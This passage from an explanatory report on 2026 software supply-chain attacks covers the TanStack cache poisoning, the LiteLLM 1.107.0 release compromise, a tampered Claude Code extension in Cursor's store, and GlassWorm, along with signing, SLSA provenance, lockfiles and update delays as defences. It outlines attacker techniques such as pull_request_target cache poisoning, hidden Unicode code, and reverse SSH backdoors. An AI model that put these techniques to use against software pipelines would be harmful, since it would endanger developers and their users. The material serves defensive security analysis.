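Anyone can work out d by factoring 33 into 3 and 11. Real RSA keys use an n of more than 600 digits, and no publicly known method can factor such a number in a practical time. Real systems also pad the hash before signing it, and many use elliptic curves instead of RSA, but the private key is still used to sign and the public key to check the signature.

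A valid signature proves that the file has not changed since somebody with the private key signed it. It does not show who that was, whether they had read the code, or whether someone had tampered with the machine that built the file. The user also needs the right public key. If the key is on the same download page as the file, an attacker who controls the page can replace both.

A release also still passes the signature check after its publisher withdraws it. If someone finds an old copy of LiteLLM 1.107.0 in a company cache and checks it against the key used at the time, it will pass, so they also need a list of known bad versions.

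A private signing key is another secret that attackers can steal. If LiteLLM had kept one beside its publish token in March, the tampered scanner could have taken both, and the attackers could have signed their uploads.

### Keyless signing with Sigstore

Sigstore, a free service for signing open-source software, does away with the stored key. Its signing program, cosign, can make a new key pair for every signature and throw the private key away afterwards. In a release job on GitHub, this works as follows:

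1. The job asks GitHub for an identity token, as it would for trusted publishing.
2. Cosign creates a key pair in memory and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks GitHub's signature on the token and issues a certificate. This is a signed statement that ties the public key to an identity, for example the workflow file `release.yml` on the main branch of a named repository. The certificate lasts about ten minutes.
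4. Cosign signs the hash of the release and discards the private key.
5. Cosign sends a record of the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's public log, which records the time.

Most users check the release after the certificate has expired, but the log entry shows that the release was signed while the certificate was valid.

Rekor accepts new entries but is built so that nobody can change old ones without detection. It hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains, forming a Merkle tree. Changing any entry would change that final hash, so anyone who had kept an earlier copy of it could detect the change. To confirm that an entry is in the tree, a user needs about one hash per level, or roughly 30 for a log of a billion entries.

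A successful keyless check proves that a job with the named identity signed these exact bytes at about the logged time. It doesn't prove what code the job ran or who started it. The user must also specify which identity to expect, because anyone with a GitHub account can run a workflow and get a genuine Sigstore certificate for it. A program that accepts any valid Sigstore signature would therefore accept an attacker's.

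### Provenance and the SLSA build levels

A provenance attestation provides more information than a signature on the file alone, because it links the file's hash to the source repository, workflow and build platform that produced it. SLSA's build levels grade how much a user can rely on the attestation.

| Build level | Requirement | What valid provenance shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
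| 1 | The producer supplies provenance | The producer's own account of the build | Whether that account is true |
| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | The package came from the named repository and build system | Whether another job, or code inside this one, interfered |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds and keeps its signing secrets away from build steps | The platform turned the named source into the package without outside interference | Whether the source and the build instructions were safe |

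SLSA Level 3 requires builds to be isolated. A build must not be able to plant false entries in a cache that another build uses, influence the environment of a later build, or access the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs the provenance.

The provenance that npm generates reaches Level 2. This protects against an impostor who imitates a company's package, because the impostor cannot get provenance from the company's repository. But users must still trust every developer who can influence the pipeline, whereas at Level 3 they trust the platform instead. To reach Level 3 on GitHub, a project calls a shared release workflow rather than writing its own, so users must trust whoever controls that workflow.

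### Mini Shai-Hulud

Attackers exploited the gap between Levels 2 and 3 when they poisoned TanStack's build cache on 11 May 2026. Their 84 malicious releases covered 42 packages, and the malware spread from there. The campaign, known as Mini Shai-Hulud, reached more than 170 npm packages, including some from the French AI company Mistral AI. It also reached two PyPI packages, including Mistral's Python library, where the malicious code ran as soon as a program imported the library.

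TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026) confirms that npm accepted the releases through the project's trusted publishing and that nobody stole an npm token. It does not say whether the packages had valid provenance, but SLSA says they did. The attackers' code used the release job's identity token to get a certificate from Fulcio, and the resulting attestations correctly named the TanStack repository, its release workflow and its main branch. Users could not distinguish them from the attestations on TanStack's normal releases. Several reports described the attestations as Level 3, but SLSA says they were Level 2.

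This SLSA finding applies only to TanStack's packages. Malware can use a stolen npm token to republish a victim's package without provenance, so other packages in the campaign may have lacked provenance.

The attackers renamed their copy of the TanStack repository so that a search for copies would miss it, and wrote the malicious commit under an invented identity that imitated Anthropic's Claude. They then proposed a change that they described as simplifying the build. TanStack's ordinary tests needed a maintainer's approval to run because the contributor was new. But a second job, which measured the size of the packages, used the `pull_request_target` trigger and ran the attackers' code immediately.

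The job's author had tried to give it read-only access, but that setting did not cover the cache, which GitHub's machines write to with a separate internal token. At 11:29 UTC the job saved a poisoned 1.1-gigabyte cache under the name that the release workflow would later look for. Two minutes later the attackers changed their proposal so that it showed no altered files, closed it and deleted the branch. Nothing more happened for almost eight hours, until a maintainer merged an unrelated fix and started a release.

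The release job then restored the cache and ran the malware. The job's tests failed and it skipped its publishing step, but the malware uploaded the packages anyway. TanStack considers the test failure lucky, because a payload that didn't break the tests might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

An outside researcher reported the attack at about 19:50, half an hour after the first upload. TanStack had no alerts of its own. It had to wait for npm's staff to remove the packages, because npm does not let maintainers remove a version that other packages depend on. Some of the damage surfaced months later. In September, the security company CrowdSec said that somebody had used a GitHub token linked to the attack to copy about 170 private repositories, according to The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026). The token came from a former employee's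 account.

Patch Day Alert, citing an analysis by Enclave.ai, calls the TanStack packages the first documented malicious npm releases with working provenance. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that ten malicious versions of a code generator, released later, in August, all had valid provenance. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in September the security company CloudSEK linked another campaign, GHAPPIER, to a compromised npm package with valid provenance.

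### LiteLLM 1.107.0

TanStack's attackers got their code into an otherwise normal release job, while LiteLLM's attackers had enough authority to choose what the release job built.

The incident began on 27 May, when a configuration file containing a master key went into a public repository. The key gave access to LiteLLM's internal copy of its Agent Platform, an experimental system for running coding agents that propose changes on GitHub. LiteLLM noticed quickly, overwrote the commit and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key, according to Jensen and Wang (2026) in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*. Overwriting a commit does not delete copies other people have made, and GitHub can keep serving the old commit to anyone who knows its hash.

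On 10 October, 136 days later, attackers used the key to enter the platform. LiteLLM had given its agents there a GitHub token so they could propose changes. The token came from the command-line login of the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave access to every repository. A token limited to the relevant repositories and tied to a service account would have been enough. GitHub normally requires an owner to repeat two-factor authentication before sensitive changes, but it does not require this of someone using such a token.

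The attackers then added their own jobs to branches of internal repositories and collected the secrets available to those repositories' pipelines. This gave them the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. They also got into several other internal systems, where they looked mainly for keys to AI providers.

LiteLLM publishes from a separate repository called `project-releaser`. The attackers first proposed a change that would make it fetch the package from their own malicious repository, but strict approval rules on `project-releaser` blocked the proposal. They then used the owner's token to bypass and disable the restrictions, and pushed the change themselves.

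Releases also needed approval. Normally an authorised engineer starts a release and a special account, locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, approves it. Earlier that week LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to ship bug fixes more often, letting any engineer approve a release that another had started. The attackers had stolen tokens for two accounts, so they started the release with one and approved it with the other.

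The malicious version went out to PyPI and the Docker image registries at about 11:40 UTC, which was 4:40 a.m. in California. LiteLLM noticed shortly before 13:00. It froze the PyPI release by 13:23 and removed the Docker images by 14:20, after waking the people who had access to them. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, identifies two malicious files that ran every time Python started. One was a `.pth` file that stole credentials, as in March, and the other was a backdoor in `sitecustomize.py`, which Python loads at startup if it exists.

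### Why the March hardening did not help

After the March attack, LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing, moved testing and releasing into different repositories, and made its Docker image tags immutable, as Dholakia (2026) describes in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*. Trusted publishing protects against stolen publish tokens, and immutable tags protect against an intruder replacing an existing image. In October the attackers instead published a new version through the real release job, so PyPI accepted the upload and the immutable tags had no effect. The separate repository delayed them only until they used the owner's token, which worked in both repositories.

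LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges in *What we are changing after October 21* that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. The weak points were in parts it had not strengthened: an unrevoked key, an experimental platform with an owner's token, and an approval rule that LiteLLM could relax for convenience. LiteLLM's update of 26 May, the day before the key leaked, still listed automated workflow scanning for `project-releaser` as future work. Such a scanner looks for unsafe settings in workflow files and would not have stopped someone with owner access.

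LiteLLM replaced its signing key for Docker images on 23 October. At first, GitHub did not show the commit that introduced the new key as verified. An attacker might also announce a "replacement" key after an incident, so careful users had reason to doubt this one. A week later, LiteLLM corrected the problem and published the key's fingerprint, a short hash users can check the key against.

On 15 November it moved to keyless signing, starting with version 1.111.0-dev.3. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the check that LiteLLM recommended for its release of 4 December. In outline, it is:

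```
cosign verify
  --certificate-identity     <release.yml on the main branch of BerriAI/project-releaser>
  --certificate-oidc-issuer  <GitHub's identity service>
  <the Docker image>
```

The move leaves no stored signing key for an attacker to steal, and it ties each signature to a named workflow. However, that workflow belongs to the repository that the attackers altered in October. If someone gained the same owner access and changed the main branch again, the malicious image would pass this check too.

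### Approval that a stolen token cannot give

Requiring approval from a separate device might have stopped the October release, but only if the attackers could not turn the requirement off. Jensen and Wang concede that the attackers could have used the owner's token to relax or remove it. They think the attackers used several tokens to keep conspicuous entries out of the audit logs. If so, the requirement would have forced the attackers to make one more conspicuous change, but they had already disabled the repository's restrictions and nobody had stopped them.

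A rule is stronger if the GitHub owner's account cannot change it. npm's staged publishing works this way because the registry enforces the approval. Where a registry has no such feature, a project can require a second signature from a person whose private key never leaves a hardware device. Users' systems would accept a release only with both signatures. An attacker who controlled the GitHub organisation could then build a release and get the pipeline's signature, but not the person's.

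This requires someone with the device to be available for each release, and LiteLLM relaxed its rule under that kind of pressure. Giving a colleague a second device would allow more frequent releases without removing the protection. The approver also needs something to review, such as the source commit and a list of the files changed since the last version, because approving whatever the pipeline produces without checking it adds very little protection.

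A person asked to approve TanStack's release job before it started would probably have agreed, because the maintainers had merged genuine fixes that evening. Approval after the upload but before publication would have had a better chance of catching the attack, because the reviewer would have seen dozens of packages waiting in the registry from a job that had skipped its publishing step. TanStack observes that trusted publishing has no review of individual releases, and any code in the workflow can get a token that can publish packages.

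### Rules about where the code came from

A company can refuse packages unless their provenance lists an approved repository, workflow and branch. Requiring the main branch would catch packages whose provenance lists a temporary branch, like those the attackers used at Red Hat in June. It would not have helped with TanStack, where the repository, workflow and branch were all correct.

A rule that checked only the signer would have let the malicious version of LiteLLM through, because the signing job belonged to the genuine `project-releaser` repository even though the code came from somewhere else. If the attestation had also recorded the repository and commit from which the job fetched the package, and users' systems had required that repository to be LiteLLM's main one, they would have rejected the package. The users or the registry have to enforce this requirement, because an attacker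 who can rewrite the release workflow can delete any check inside it.

According to SLSA, Level 3 isolation would have blocked the poisoned cache in the TanStack attack. It would have made no difference in the LiteLLM attack, because even a perfectly isolated platform could have built the attackers' repository as instructed.

The Source Track in version 1.2 of the SLSA standard covers some of what isolation does not. It records who was involved in adding a commit to a repository, whether the required reviews took place and whether branch protections were active. Users who demanded this evidence for `project-releaser` could have rejected a release made after somebody had disabled the protections and pushed an unreviewed change. The Source Track would have helped less at TanStack, because the malware entered through the cache and the commits on the main branch were legitimate.

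### Comparing the package with its source

Both attacks left differences between the published package and the project's public code. OSV's *Malware in @tanstack/* packages exfiltrates cloud credentials, GitHub tokens, and SSH keys* (2026) describes a script of about 2.3 megabytes that was at the top level of each malicious TanStack package but missing from the package's own list of contents. The attackers also added an optional dependency on a package that does not exist on npm. The dependency pointed npm to a commit in a copy of TanStack's repository, and GitHub serves that commit under the original project's address.

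The dependency ran its script and then failed by design. npm ignores the failure of an optional dependency, so it discarded this one and left no trace in the folder of installed packages. Reviewers therefore needed to check the downloaded archive before installation. They can download and unpack an npm package without running its scripts, then look for new files, dependencies and install scripts.

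Comparing LiteLLM 1.107.0 with the official repository should have revealed the two startup files. A gateway library rarely needs to run code each time Python starts, so an automated rule could hold any new `.pth` or `sitecustomize.py` file for human review.

Build tools often compile, combine or compress code, which makes a line-by-line comparison impractical for many packages. Projects can solve this with reproducible builds, which hold constant everything that affects the result, including tool versions, dependencies and timestamps, so that anyone who builds the same source gets an identical file. An independent group then rebuilds each release on its own machines and compares the hashes. Without the poisoned cache, a rebuild of the TanStack packages would not have matched the published files. A rebuild of LiteLLM would also have differed if the group had started from the official repository,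 but following the altered instructions in `project-releaser` would have reproduced the malware.

SLSA also suggests installing packages directly from a trusted rebuilder, which avoids the original pipeline. Few projects have such a rebuilder today, and a malicious change that reaches the official source would still be in every copy.

### Watching for releases nobody planned

Sigstore's log is public, so a project can watch it for new signatures in its own name. Monitoring can shorten the time a malicious version stays available, though it does not prevent the first upload. An alert at 11:40 UTC on 21 October, sent to someone who was awake and not using a compromised account, could have given LiteLLM more than an hour's head start. Registry notices about new versions can do the same and also cover unsigned uploads.

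Each log entry for TanStack would have looked normal on its own, because it named the real workflow on the real branch. The sign of an attack was the entries' link to failed jobs. SLSA recommends an alert whenever a package appears from a workflow run that ends in failure. In TanStack's timeline, the first job failed at 19:20:47, eight seconds after the first uploads, and the second group of packages arrived at 19:26:14. An automatic response would have had about five and a half minutes to cancel the second job, which was already running, or to block publishing.

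TanStack has since removed its `pull_request_target` workflows, pinned its third-party steps and added automatic scanning of workflow files. It also now requires phishing-resistant two-factor authentication.

### The attacks that signing does stop

Signatures are effective against the many attackers who never get inside the pipeline that signs the releases. But a "verified" badge is a problem when it encourages more trust than the check supports, because it can persuade people to install malware.

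In March, the attackers used a stolen token to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI. If users had required provenance from LiteLLM's release workflow, both versions would have failed the check, because the attackers had no job in that workflow to generate it. The malicious version of Cline also lacked the project's usual attestation, and the forged Trivy commits lacked the GitHub signatures that the originals had. A signature can also expose a file swapped on a mirror or an update server, as happened to Notepad++ users in 2025, unless the attacker also has the signing key.

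These checks only work if missing evidence blocks the installation. Cline's users received the version without an attestation because nothing on their machines required one. A company can set its package mirror to refuse a new version that lacks provenance when earlier versions of the package had it. Some legitimate releases will fail this test, such as an urgent fix that a maintainer publishes by hand, and somebody will have to review them.

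Hardening also made the second attack on LiteLLM take more work. One stolen publish token was enough in March, but in October the attackers needed three GitHub tokens and eleven days, and had to use an owner's account to disable protections. They left traces in the logs at several points, but LiteLLM did not stop them before the release went out.

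## Choosing editor extensions and deciding when to update

An attacker who can't get into a publisher's pipeline may still tamper with the store that distributes the publisher's files. This happened to Anthropic's Claude Code extension on 29 October 2026, in the store Cursor ran for its editor's users. Developers can't read the code of every update, but they can choose which extensions to run and how soon to accept a new version.

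### From the publisher to the editor

A VS Code extension is a zip archive whose name ends in `.vsix`. It contains JavaScript code and a file called `package.json`, which gives the extension's name and version. It reaches a developer in four steps:

1. The publisher builds the archive and uploads it to a store, often with a publish token.
2. The store scans the archive for known malware and lists it under an identifier that combines the publisher's name with the extension's, such as `anthropic.claude-code`.
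3. The editor regularly asks the store for newer versions and, by default, installs them without asking the user.
4. The editor runs the extension's main file when a certain event occurs, such as the end of startup or the opening of a Python file.

Extensions run with the developer's own permissions and, unlike phone apps, can read files, start programs or contact a server without asking permission. VS Code has a Restricted Mode for folders the user does not trust, which switches off or limits many extensions. This protects against malicious projects but not malicious extensions. Since early 2025, VS Code has also asked users to confirm that they trust a publisher before installing its extensions for the first time, but it doesn't ask again for updates.

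Extensions can also read the editor's own secrets. According to VPNCentral's *Cursor extension flaw can expose developer API keys and session tokens*, the security company LayerX reported to Cursor in February 2026 that an installed extension could read the API keys and session tokens Cursor had stored. Cursor replied that extensions operate within the same trust boundary as the user, and that any local program with access to the files could read the same data.

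### Unclaimed names in a second store

Microsoft publishes most of VS Code's source code under an open licence, so other companies can build their own editors from it. But the terms of Microsoft's extension store allow only Microsoft's own products to use it. Cursor, Windsurf and Google's Antigravity therefore rely on Open VSX, a separate store run by the non-profit Eclipse Foundation. Some of Microsoft's own extensions also have licences that exclude other editors, so people who use those editors need substitutes.

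Registering a publisher name in one store does not reserve it in the other. If a company has published only in Microsoft's store, a stranger may be able to register its name on Open VSX.

Koi Security, a company that studies extensions, found that several of these editors made the problem worse. They had inherited Microsoft's list of extensions to recommend when they detect a certain kind of file or program. Some of those extensions did not exist on Open VSX, and nobody had claimed their publishers' names there. An attacker could have registered a name, uploaded malware and let the editor recommend it. Koi registered the names itself and uploaded empty placeholders, and at least 500 people installed the placeholder for a PostgreSQL database extension. Advice to avoid unfamiliar extensions would not have helped them much, because their editor had recommended this one.

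It is safer to start from the vendor's website and follow its link to the store the editor uses. If the vendor links only to Microsoft's store, an extension with the same name on Open VSX may come from someone else. Verification marks help a little. Microsoft's mark shows that the publisher controls a web domain, and Open VSX's shows that its staff have confirmed who owns the name. Neither involves a code review. Download counts are weaker evidence because attackers can inflate them with automated downloads, and the source repository link is whatever the publisher typed in.

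### GlassWorm and extensions that turn malicious later

Even a careful check at installation gives little assurance that an extension's next update will be safe. GlassWorm, a malware campaign that Koi Security discovered on Open VSX in October 2025, has repeatedly exploited this.

The first GlassWorm extensions hid their code in Unicode characters that editors don't display, so a reviewer saw only blank space where the code was. A short piece of ordinary code decoded the hidden characters and ran them. The malware stole cryptocurrency and credentials for npm, GitHub and Open VSX, which could let the attackers tamper with more extensions. Koi called it a self-spreading worm and counted about 35,800 installs, but the Open VSX team said that the malware did not spread by itself and that the count included downloads by bots. The team also said that publishers had leaked some of the tokens the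 attackers used.

In January 2026 the attackers used an established developer's publishing access to release malicious updates to four extensions. The four had more than 22,000 downloads in total, and some had been harmless for two years. Anyone who had checked the developer's history before installing them would have found nothing wrong.

Socket described another method in March. An extension can list other extensions that it needs, and the editor installs those automatically. The attackers published harmless extensions, waited for people to install them, and released an update that added a malicious extension to the list. The original extension's own code could stay clean. In April Socket linked 73 more extensions to the campaign. Most were still dormant copies of popular tools, but a handful had already turned malicious through an update.

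Every unused extension is a risk with no benefit, because its publisher, or a thief with the publisher's token, can still update it. Developers can remove these extensions in a few minutes. When they review an update to an extension they keep, they should check its list of required extensions as well as its code.

### The tampered Claude Code extension

The attack on Cursor's store began at Fireworks AI, which trains and runs AI models for business customers. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to an online storage bucket that the two companies used to share data. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that Fireworks had two intrusions in October. Fireworks discovered the first on 6 October and attributed it to a well-known criminal group that stole billing information and secrets. In the second, attackers broke into a cloud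 provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and on 24 October they used that access to reach the company's development machines.

Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, says that Fireworks exposed the key but doesn't specify in which of the two intrusions. The key gave read-only access to the bucket, which held traces, or records of what a coding agent read, wrote and ran during a session. Most dated from 2025 and came from users who had not turned on Cursor's Privacy Mode. A few contained unredacted credentials, some of which still worked.

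Those credentials let the attacker into several online services that Cursor used for its business, where the attacker found archived source code, customer support emails and credentials that users had sent to the support team. A credential from Cursor's internal data then gave the attacker access to the cache behind Cursor's extension store. The store took its extensions from Open VSX and kept copies in this cache so that editors could download them quickly.

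On 29 October the attacker placed altered copies of the Claude Code extension directly in that cache. The copies carried Anthropic's genuine identifier, so users could not spot them by name. According to Cursor's *Security notice* of that day, they were online from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, a little over 11 hours. At most 5,000 users requested the affected files.

The key that Fireworks lost was read-only, which is normally a sensible limit, but it didn't contain the damage here because the files it gave access to held keys to other systems. A company that shares agent traces with a supplier can reduce this risk by first scanning them for credentials and revoking any it finds. Deleting a key from one file is not enough, because other copies of the key still work.

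### What the altered extension did

OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) describes 66 lines of malicious code at the top of `extension.js`, the extension's main file. The rest of the extension, including the Claude Code program inside it, matched the normal version. The added code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, before the user had typed anything to Claude. It suppressed nearly all of its error messages, so the extension seemed to work as usual.

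The code added the attacker's public key to the list of SSH keys that can log in to the machine, and tried to turn on the SSH service. It also tried to open a reverse tunnel, a connection from the victim's machine to the attacker's server that the attacker can use to connect back. Firewalls often allow this because the victim's machine starts the connection. Finally, the code sent the attacker a description of the machine, including the names of up to 40 environment variables that looked like credentials. It didn't send their values, so the attacker would have learned which credentials were there but needed the backdoor to take them.

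The backdoor mostly failed. According to Cursor, the extension lacked the administrator rights needed to turn on SSH on most Macs and Windows machines, and its code contained errors. Developers who had already turned on remote login may still have been exposed. Uninstalling the extension did not remove the attacker's key or the scripts that restart the tunnel.

### The wrong suspect

Early reports linked the malicious version to Anthropic. On 30 October OpenSourceMalware wrote that someone had published it to Open VSX, and asked whether the Anthropic employee who owned the listing there had lost control of the account. OpenSourceMalware conceded in the same article that it had not established where its copy came from.

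Later evidence clears Anthropic and Open VSX. Cursor says Open VSX never had the malware. Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, reports that Microsoft found its own store and the npm version of Claude Code unaffected, and that Anthropic told Microsoft that Anthropic's systems had not been compromised. Cursor's account is more credible because Cursor blamed its own cache when it had every reason to blame someone else.

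The mistake was easy to make because an extension's identifier names its publisher, not the store or cache that delivered it. Someone who mistakenly believed that Anthropic's account was the source might have distrusted the safe copies in Microsoft's store, or assumed that Cursor's copy would become safe once Anthropic changed its passwords.

Cursor's first notice also listed only version 2.1.313. Cursor's *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, the Japanese edition of the notice as updated on 30 October, adds version 2.1.312 and corrects the checksums. It reassigns a Windows checksum from 2.1.313 to 2.1.312 and removes the original Mac checksum. A security team that copied the first list into its scanner and never checked for updates could have missed infected machines.

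Cursor checked its other extensions, found them authentic and rebuilt the store. The attacker never reached the separate system Cursor uses to ship the editor. Cursor became Grok Build at the end of November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*), so people looking for advice on this attack may now need to search for both names.

The editor could have detected the altered files by checking their signatures against a key held outside the cache. Comparing their checksums with those of the same versions on Open VSX would also have exposed them. Few individual developers will compare checksums by hand, but a company that keeps its own copies of approved extensions can do it automatically for each new file.

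### Eighteen minutes of Nx Console

Five months earlier, a malicious extension had done more damage despite being available for a much shorter time. On 18 May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of Nx Console, the editor extension for the JavaScript build tool Nx, in Microsoft's store, where it stayed for 18 minutes. Nx's npm packages had already been poisoned in an August 2025 attack.

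A GitHub employee's editor was among those that installed it. GitHub said it had detected a compromised employee device with a poisoned VS Code extension, and that the attackers had copied internal repositories. The attackers claimed to have about 3,800, which GitHub called broadly consistent with its own investigation. GitHub said it had no evidence that the attackers had reached customers' repositories.

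Nx traced the release to one of its developers, whose GitHub credentials the attackers had stolen in the TanStack attack a week before. The attackers had thus used a poisoned npm package to release a poisoned extension, then used the extension to reach the internal code of the company that owns npm.

The extension had also played a part in the August 2025 attack. Some versions of Nx Console fetched the newest `nx` package from npm when the editor started, to check its version. Developers could therefore run the malicious package just by opening their editor. Holding an extension at a known version doesn't help if the extension itself downloads the latest version of something else.

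### Allowlists and fixed versions

A company can limit which extensions its developers install in VS Code with the `extensions.allowed` setting, available since the end of 2024. The setting can allow publishers, single extensions or particular versions, and an administrator can enforce it on every machine.

An allowlist of publishers would have stopped people from installing an unknown GlassWorm extension or a stranger's copy of a PostgreSQL tool, but not the malicious versions of Nx Console or Claude Code, because both used identifiers that a company using those tools would have approved. An allowlist of exact versions would have blocked the malicious Nx Console release because it was new. It might not have stopped the Claude Code attack, because the setting identifies a version by its number and the attacker had changed the file under an existing version number.

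Individual developers can get much of the same protection by turning off automatic updates. VS Code can do this for all extensions or a single one, and it can install a specific older version. A developer might then update once a week and choose versions that have been public for several days.

Updating less often reduces risk even without a minimum age for new versions. Suppose a laptop checks for updates once a day at a random time and always installs the newest version. If a malicious version is public for *h* hours, the chance that the laptop installs it is about *h*/24. That is 46% for the 11 hours of the Claude Code attack, 10% for the two and a half hours of LiteLLM's March releases, and 1.3% for the 18 minutes of Nx Console. With weekly checks, the chances fall to 6.5%, 1.5% and 0.2%. These chances are small for one laptop, but the Nx Console attackers needed to compromise only one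 laptop at the right company.

### Lockfiles

Packages offer better control than extensions. A project's `package.json` usually gives a range of acceptable versions. For example, `^1.4.0` lets npm install any later version below 2.0.0, so npm could install a malicious 1.4.1 as soon as an attacker publishes it.

A lockfile records the exact version of every package in an installation, including the dependencies of dependencies, along with each file's address and checksum, so that later installations can reproduce it. A project locked to version 1.4.0 stays on that version even if an attacker publishes 1.4.1. If the attacker replaces the file for 1.4.0 instead, the checksum no longer matches and the installation stops. Cursor's users lacked this checksum protection.

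Build pipelines should use `npm ci`, which installs what the lockfile lists and fails if the lockfile disagrees with `package.json`. `npm install` may change the lockfile to resolve such a disagreement. The Python package manager uv keeps a similar file, and its `--locked` option causes an error if the file is out of date.

Lockfiles have two common gaps. They don't cover tools that a developer runs from outside the project, for instance with `npx` or `uvx`, which can download and start a package in one step. They also have to be updated eventually, and if a developer, or a coding agent adding a dependency, does so while a malicious version is public, every colleague who installs from that lockfile will get the malware. Lockfile changes deserve review, even though they may run to thousands of lines. The reviewer can start with packages new to the project and versions only hours old.

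### Blocked install scripts

Some packages need install scripts to compile code for the user's processor, but most don't. The package manager pnpm stopped running dependencies' scripts by default in January 2025, a year and a half before npm 12 did the same. With scripts off by default, a developer can approve the few packages that need them.

This would have stopped the script that installed OpenClaw on Cline users' machines and the script that launched the Nx malware in August 2025. It also protects machines that install a package but never use it, such as a server that only checks whether dependencies are compatible.

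Attackers have already adapted. In July 2026, the month npm 12 came out, an attack got around the block on install scripts. It came through jscrambler, an npm package that makes JavaScript code hard to copy. Malware can run without an install script if it is in the ordinary code, as it was in the altered Claude Code extension.

Python needs a separate precaution because pip may run a package's build code when it installs from source code rather than from a ready-made file. The option `--only-binary :all:` prevents this by refusing source packages. It would not have stopped the malicious LiteLLM releases, whose `.pth` files ran the next time Python started.

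### How long malicious versions stayed public

A waiting period makes use of the speed with which researchers and registries find most malicious releases. The package manager ignores any version that has been public for less than a set time. If the registry removes a malicious version before that time is up, the user's machine never considers it. Several package managers now support this, though they count in different units:

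```
pnpm   minimumReleaseAge: 10080     (minutes; this is seven days)
npm    min-release-age=7            (days)
uv     exclude-newer = "7 days"
```

The table shows how waiting one day or seven days would have affected the attacks described so far, with the 2024 XZ Utils backdoor included for comparison.

| Malicious release | Time public | Does a one-day wait avoid it? | Does a seven-day wait avoid it? |
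|---|---|---|---|
| Nx Console extension, May 2026 | 18 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| Bitwarden's command-line program, April 2026 | About 90 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0, October 2026 | About 1 h 45 min on PyPI, 2 h 40 min as Docker images | Yes | Yes |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, March 2026 | About 2 h 30 min | Yes | Yes |
| axios, March 2026 | Under 3 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Telnyx, March 2026 | 3 h 42 min | Yes | Yes |
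| Cline 2.3.0, February 2026 | About 8 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code extension in Cursor's store, October 2026 | About 11 hours | Only if the genuine version was less than a day old | Only if the genuine version was less than a week old |
| Moved `trivy-action` tags, March 2026 | Up to 12 hours | No, because the tags were old | No, because the tags were old |
| XZ Utils 5.6.0, 2024 | About five weeks | No | No |

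Waiting one day before updating would have avoided all seven of the 2026 attacks in which the attackers published a new version in the ordinary way. One of these was LiteLLM 1.107.0, which had passed every check in LiteLLM's own pipeline. Users can set this delay for free, without any special knowledge of the attacks.

Waiting to update is unreliable when an attacker changes a version that is already public. A rule based on publication dates would not have flagged `trivy-action` 0.34.0 as new, and the attackers also copied the dates of the original commits. In Cursor's case, whether waiting would have helped depends on when Anthropic released the genuine 2.1.312 and 2.1.313, because the altered files had the same version numbers. A project therefore needs checksums and commit hashes to protect against replaced files, as well as a waiting period for new ones.

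The table contains mainly attacks that people discovered quickly, so a seven-day wait looks no better in it than a one-day wait. William Woodruff, the developer of the workflow scanner Zizmor, looked at ten supply-chain attacks in 2025 and found that eight had a window of less than a week. A longer wait also allows for weekends and for registries that respond slowly to reports. Some malware outlasts any practical wait. For example, the malicious package codexui-android stayed available for so long that a short wait would not have avoided it, and a library that fetches its instructions from a server can stay harmless for as long as the attacker likes.

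Delaying updates is less convenient in editors than in package managers. If an editor has no waiting period, a developer can approximate one by turning off automatic updates and manually selecting an older version. This matters most for extensions that hold credentials or run commands, and coding agents do both.

### Urgent fixes

The main drawback of waiting to update is that it also delays security fixes. When LiteLLM released version 1.83.11, which fixed the vulnerability CVE-2026-40217, anyone could compare it with the previous version and work out what had been wrong. A company that strictly waited seven days before every update would have given attackers a week to use that knowledge against its gateway.

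The risk of delaying an update depends on where the software runs. Attackers on the internet can target a public gateway within hours of a fix's release, so its owner has good reason to update at once. An extension that formats text on a laptop is much harder to attack from outside, so a week's delay in updating it rarely matters. Most updates aren't security fixes, and delaying those only means getting a new feature a few days later.

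Dependabot, GitHub's service for proposing updates, applies its waiting period to ordinary updates but not to those that fix a vulnerability in GitHub's advisory database. To skip the wait, an attacker would have to get a false advisory into the database, because writing "urgent security fix" in the release notes would not be enough. pnpm lets a project exempt particular packages from its waiting period.

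An exemption should cover one version, not the whole package. The person who grants it can read the advisory on the project's own site, check that it names that version, and compare the new files with the old ones. This takes perhaps half an hour for a small fix. If a company had exempted LiteLLM altogether because gateways need fast patches, the waiting period would not have protected it in March or October, when the newest version was malicious.

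### Who installs first

One argument against waiting a week to update is that if everyone did so, nobody would discover the malware until the week was over, and the wait would protect no one. People who wait would also be relying on others to get infected first.

Victims do discover some malicious releases. Callum McMahon found the malicious LiteLLM release in March because it had reached his own machine. But much detection doesn't depend on victims. Security companies download new packages as they appear, compare them with earlier versions and run them in isolated machines that hold no real credentials. An outside researcher reported the TanStack packages within about half an hour. Anyone who looks at the registry can see warning signs such as a missing attestation, as in Cline's case, even if no one has installed the package. Registries can also scan a release before they make it public,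 as npm does for staged releases.

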